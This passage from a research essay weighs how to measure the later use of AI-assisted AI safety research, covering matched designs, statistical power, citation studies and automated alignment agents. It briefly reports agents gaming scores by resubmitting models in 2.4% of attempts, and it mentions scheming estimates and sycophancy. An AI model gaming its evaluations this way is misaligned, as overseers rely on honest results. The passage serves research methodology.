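2. They pair each AI-assisted paper with an unassisted one from the same subfield, the same quarter and the same type of institution, such as a company or a university. If several papers fit, they pick one at random. If none fits, they drop the AI-assisted paper.
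3. They announce a citation window in advance, such as 730 days from each paper's own publication date, and leave out authors' citations of themselves.
4. Readers who don't know which papers had AI assistance look at each citing passage and record whether the later work mentions the paper, criticises it, uses it or depends on it.
5. The evaluators record adoption and extension as separate outcomes and don't add them to the citation count.

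Zhao and colleagues matched on publication time and field in their study of invented references. In AI safety, the type of institution also matters because companies' papers tend to attract more citations. AI-assisted papers might lead after six months and trail after two years, so fixing the time window in advance stops evaluators from choosing the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

Suppose one pair consists of two university papers on lie detectors for language models. After 730 days, the AI-assisted paper has 30 citations, three of them from projects that depend on it. The unassisted paper has 20 citations, five of them from such projects, and a company has adopted its detector. A single combined score could hide the fact that the AI-assisted paper is ahead only on citations.

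### Differences that matching leaves

Even within a pair, the AI-assisted paper may come from a stronger team. Companies that build AI models can use them before anyone else, and well-funded groups can afford more agents. If strong teams adopt AI earlier, the comparison will overstate the benefit of AI assistance. For help with writing, however, the bias could run the other way. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of AI writing in papers by smaller and less experienced teams, and Feng's team found them more often in papers whose first authors worked outside English-speaking countries. Matching on the authors' earlier citations would help reduce both biases.

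AI-assisted papers may also be about more fashionable topics, which would again exaggerate the benefit. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) found that papers citing at least one piece of AI research received more citations over five years. The advantage grew with the share of such references, then levelled off. AI safety researchers who use agents every day may choose to study agents, which are a popular subject. Matching papers on the same narrow question would remove more of this bias than matching them by subfield, but fewer papers would have a match.

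Good writing can attract readers who then mention a paper in their introductions. It should therefore raise background citations more than citations from projects that depend on the result. If AI-assisted papers get more background citations than unassisted papers but no more citations from dependent projects, better writing is a likely explanation.

Readers' time is also limited, so one paper's citations can come at the expense of another's. Suppose 100 papers share 1,000 citations, and half of them have more appealing abstracts written with AI. If the AI-assisted papers then average 12 citations and the others 8, the comparison shows a 50% advantage, although the field uses no more research than before. If AI also doubles the number of papers while readers' time stays the same, papers in both groups may get less attention, and a comparison between the groups would not show that loss.

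A funder could remove the differences in teams and topics by approving projects first and then randomly choosing which ones get AI agents. Polished prose and competition for readers would still affect the result.

### How many papers the comparison needs

Citation counts are so skewed that researchers usually compare their logarithms. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of log citations and $\delta$ the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

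$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

papers. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and a difference of 25%, $\delta$ is $\ln 1.25$, or 0.223, and $n$ is about 450.

Few subfields are that large. Interpretability, the largest at the three main machine-learning conferences, had 657 papers there from 2019 to 2026. If its share of all safety papers stayed the same, it would have about 280 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS. The last column assumes that half of these papers are AI-assisted and that each can be matched with an unassisted one.

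| Difference in citations | Papers needed in each group | Years of interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,490 | 18 |
| 25% | 450 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 140 | 1 |
| 100% | 50 | 0.3 |

A comparison using a single year of interpretability papers could therefore detect a difference of about 50%, but probably not one of 25%. AI control had only nine conference papers in all those years, so a comparison there could show almost nothing.

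Good matching reduces the number of papers needed. If the log citations of paired papers have a correlation of 0.3, about 320 pairs are enough to detect a 25% difference. If sorting errors put a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the comparison needs nearly three times as many papers. Unassisted papers may also become scarce. If only 56 of 280 papers were unassisted, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would rise from about 50% to 65%, and the few remaining authors who avoid AI might be unusual in other ways.

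Pooling every subfield would give a larger sample, since the conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 even without NeurIPS. But the average could hide opposite effects, such as a benefit in robustness research and harm in theory. A smaller complication is that zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every paper's citation count before taking logarithms. This makes the percentages harder to interpret when most counts are low.

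Comparing the most informative outcomes requires the largest samples because those outcomes are rare. If laboratories adopted 4% of unassisted results and 6% of AI-assisted ones, detecting the difference would take about 1,900 papers in each group. A funder could more easily study adoption by interviewing engineers about a few dozen results, but would lose the statistical comparison.

### Evidence from other sciences

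No published study seems to have made this comparison for AI safety. The closest studies cover science more broadly, and they agree more on whether researchers who use AI write more than on whether others use their work more.

#### More papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more preprints, relative to similar non-users, after their abstracts first showed signs of language model use. The estimated increase was 36% on the preprint site for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. It was especially large for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if the models mainly made it easier to write in English.

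Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that part of this rise could come from how the study dated adoption. The study dated each author's adoption to the month of their first flagged paper. The month before therefore had no flagged papers, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers of any kind. Later months look productive by comparison, even if the author's habits never changed. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution and the detector flags 15% of papers at random, output appears to rise by about 18%.

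Renault and colleagues then replaced the detector with a meaningless rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent rise was about as large as with the real detector. They also found a smaller rise when they applied the detector to a period before ChatGPT existed.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. When random flags were as common as the detector's, the rise with the detector was still about 13% to 20% larger than with random flags. A stricter comparison that included future users in the control group gave a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. Another comparison, without a control group, gave 17% to 25%. They do not claim that language models caused any of these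 increases. Researchers who use the models probably write more, but perhaps by much less than the first estimates suggested.

#### Writing and quality

In the original study, preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference followed the same pattern. Readers who take complex writing as a sign of careful research may therefore favour some of the weaker AI-assisted papers, at least until they try to use the results.

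#### Citations

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the matched design. They estimated how much of the text AI had modified in 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature families of journals, and counted each paper's citations in its first 365 days. Papers with more signs of AI writing received more citations. The researchers also used propensity score matching, which pairs papers that had a similar estimated chance of being AI-assisted. Matching can only balance characteristics that the researchers measured, so a more ambitious team or a more exciting question could still explain the difference. Their estimates of AI modification were slightly above zero even before ChatGPT, and they warn that professional editing or an author's command of English can affect these estimates.

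Feng and colleagues studied 69,209 papers in health informatics. The AI-assisted papers had fewer citations in total, largely because they were newer, but within 24 months of publication they were cited at least as often as the others. If the study had compared only total citations, readers might have concluded that AI made papers less useful.

Another comparison gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that 2023 papers containing words that language models overuse received 1.04 times the average number of citations for their category. Papers from 2016 to 2022 with the same words had received 1.10 to 1.24 times the average. AI may have made the 2023 papers worse, but ChatGPT may also have spread the words from a small group of successful authors to more ordinary authors.

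Studies of AI as a research method report much larger effects, but they answer a different question. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. But the paper counts older statistical tools, such as principal component analysis, as AI. A similar classifier would flag almost every AI safety paper as using AI, since nearly all discuss AI methods.

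Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers collectively covered a narrower range of topics, and that papers citing an AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing other work. Errors in a popular paper are less likely to be found if the researchers building on it ignore one another's work than if they debate it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Research adopting AI tended to be more novel as well as more cited, though the extent depended on how researchers adopted it.

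*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates that the impact of ideas generated by AI agents is 21.3% lower than that of human papers building on the same earlier work. Nobody had carried out the ideas, so their impact was estimated from the citations of similar papers. For real papers, estimates made this way correlated only at about 0.16 with the papers' own citations, so the estimates are weak evidence about any particular idea.

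Overall, AI help with writing doesn't seem to reduce early citations much and may increase them. This is weak evidence about AI safety research in which agents choose the ideas and run the experiments. Hao's team left out computer science, and Kusumegi's team left the main AI subjects out of its estimates of output.

### Later use of automated alignment research

A few projects have let AI agents do most of the research, and their results are recent enough that any later use is easy to track. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude agents that worked on how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weaker model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Results are scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does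 as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had used to develop it. Another of their methods did well on mathematics but worsened the programming results.

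The researchers then tested an agent-made method for adoption in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method did not pass, as the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that the company tried the agents' most effective method, but the technical account describes one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The trial therefore shows that one good result failed to transfer, but it leaves open whether the best method would transfer. The team also suspects that its own way of getting judgments from the model was too simple.

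The clearest extension so far is an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It kept the setup of parallel agents that share results on a forum and applied it to ten kinds of misbehaviour. But Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the earlier project, so the study is closer to researchers continuing their own work than to others adopting it. It also reused the system of agents, not the training methods the agents invented.

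In one trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its solution, so the score may overstate how well the solution works. The trial suggests that a company could use such a method, but the released model's score came from Anthropic's usual training.

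Anthropic has published the software so that others can build on it. By early October 2026, no outside group seemed to have reported replicating the results or adopting the agents' methods. This is only slight evidence against them, because one study had been out for two months and the other for six. Outside researchers would also need time to test whether a method works on their own models, since the Sonnet 4 trial showed that it might not.

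### When AI systems are the later users

AI agents already build on earlier research, but an agent's decision to try a method is much weaker evidence than a person's that anyone thought the method was promising. A person who spends 480 hours extending a method gives up three months she could have spent on something else. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, those hours would cost $72,000 for a person and about $1,900 for an agent.

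Agents can also produce many citations at once. In the same study they wrote up 1,601 methods, each of which had to cite at least five earlier works, so the write-ups contain more than 8,000 citations. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents mostly settled on one approach from the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single earlier idea. If a database counted the write-ups as papers, the earlier work behind that idea could gain a hundred or more citations from one experiment. Algaba and colleagues found that language models favour papers that are already famous, which would add to such a lead.

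The agents did respond to evidence, though. On jailbreaks, they switched to another training method once it performed better. Where a reliable score exists, agents' use of earlier work may follow results more closely than people's does, because the agents test what they use and record how it performed. The score can still be misleading, since 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Arguments about future AI systems have no score for agents to follow.

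The main advantage of studying agents is that researchers can rerun the agents' work with one source of ideas removed. Chen and colleagues did this for research on sycophancy. Agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with a forum for sharing results and 17.1% without it. They achieved 29.4% with a survey of earlier literature and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of these differences. But repeating the experiment many times with and without a particular paper would estimate that paper's counterfactual value to the agents, which citation counts cannot do.

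They also started 30 runs with an idea from an experienced safety researcher and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. A measure of later use would count every one of those human ideas as used, although on average they made no clear difference. Human research may still be useful to agents, since both groups had read the same literature, most of which people wrote.

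A comparison of AI-assisted with unassisted research should record uptake by people and by agents separately. Agents might find it easier to build on work by similar agents, for example because the code is laid out in a familiar way, which would favour AI-assisted papers whether or not they were better. Agents' uptake also poorly predicts people's, since the AI proposals that Zhong and colleagues collected overlapped little with what researchers went on to do.

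Bowkis and colleagues describe a kind of automated research programme in which agents and people would study how to align the next AI system, then combine their findings into one estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers). A result's most important later use might be its effect on that estimate, which could be large even if the result is never cited. Evaluators could measure this effect by recalculating the estimate without the result, but a persuasive mistake would change the estimate just as much as a real discovery.
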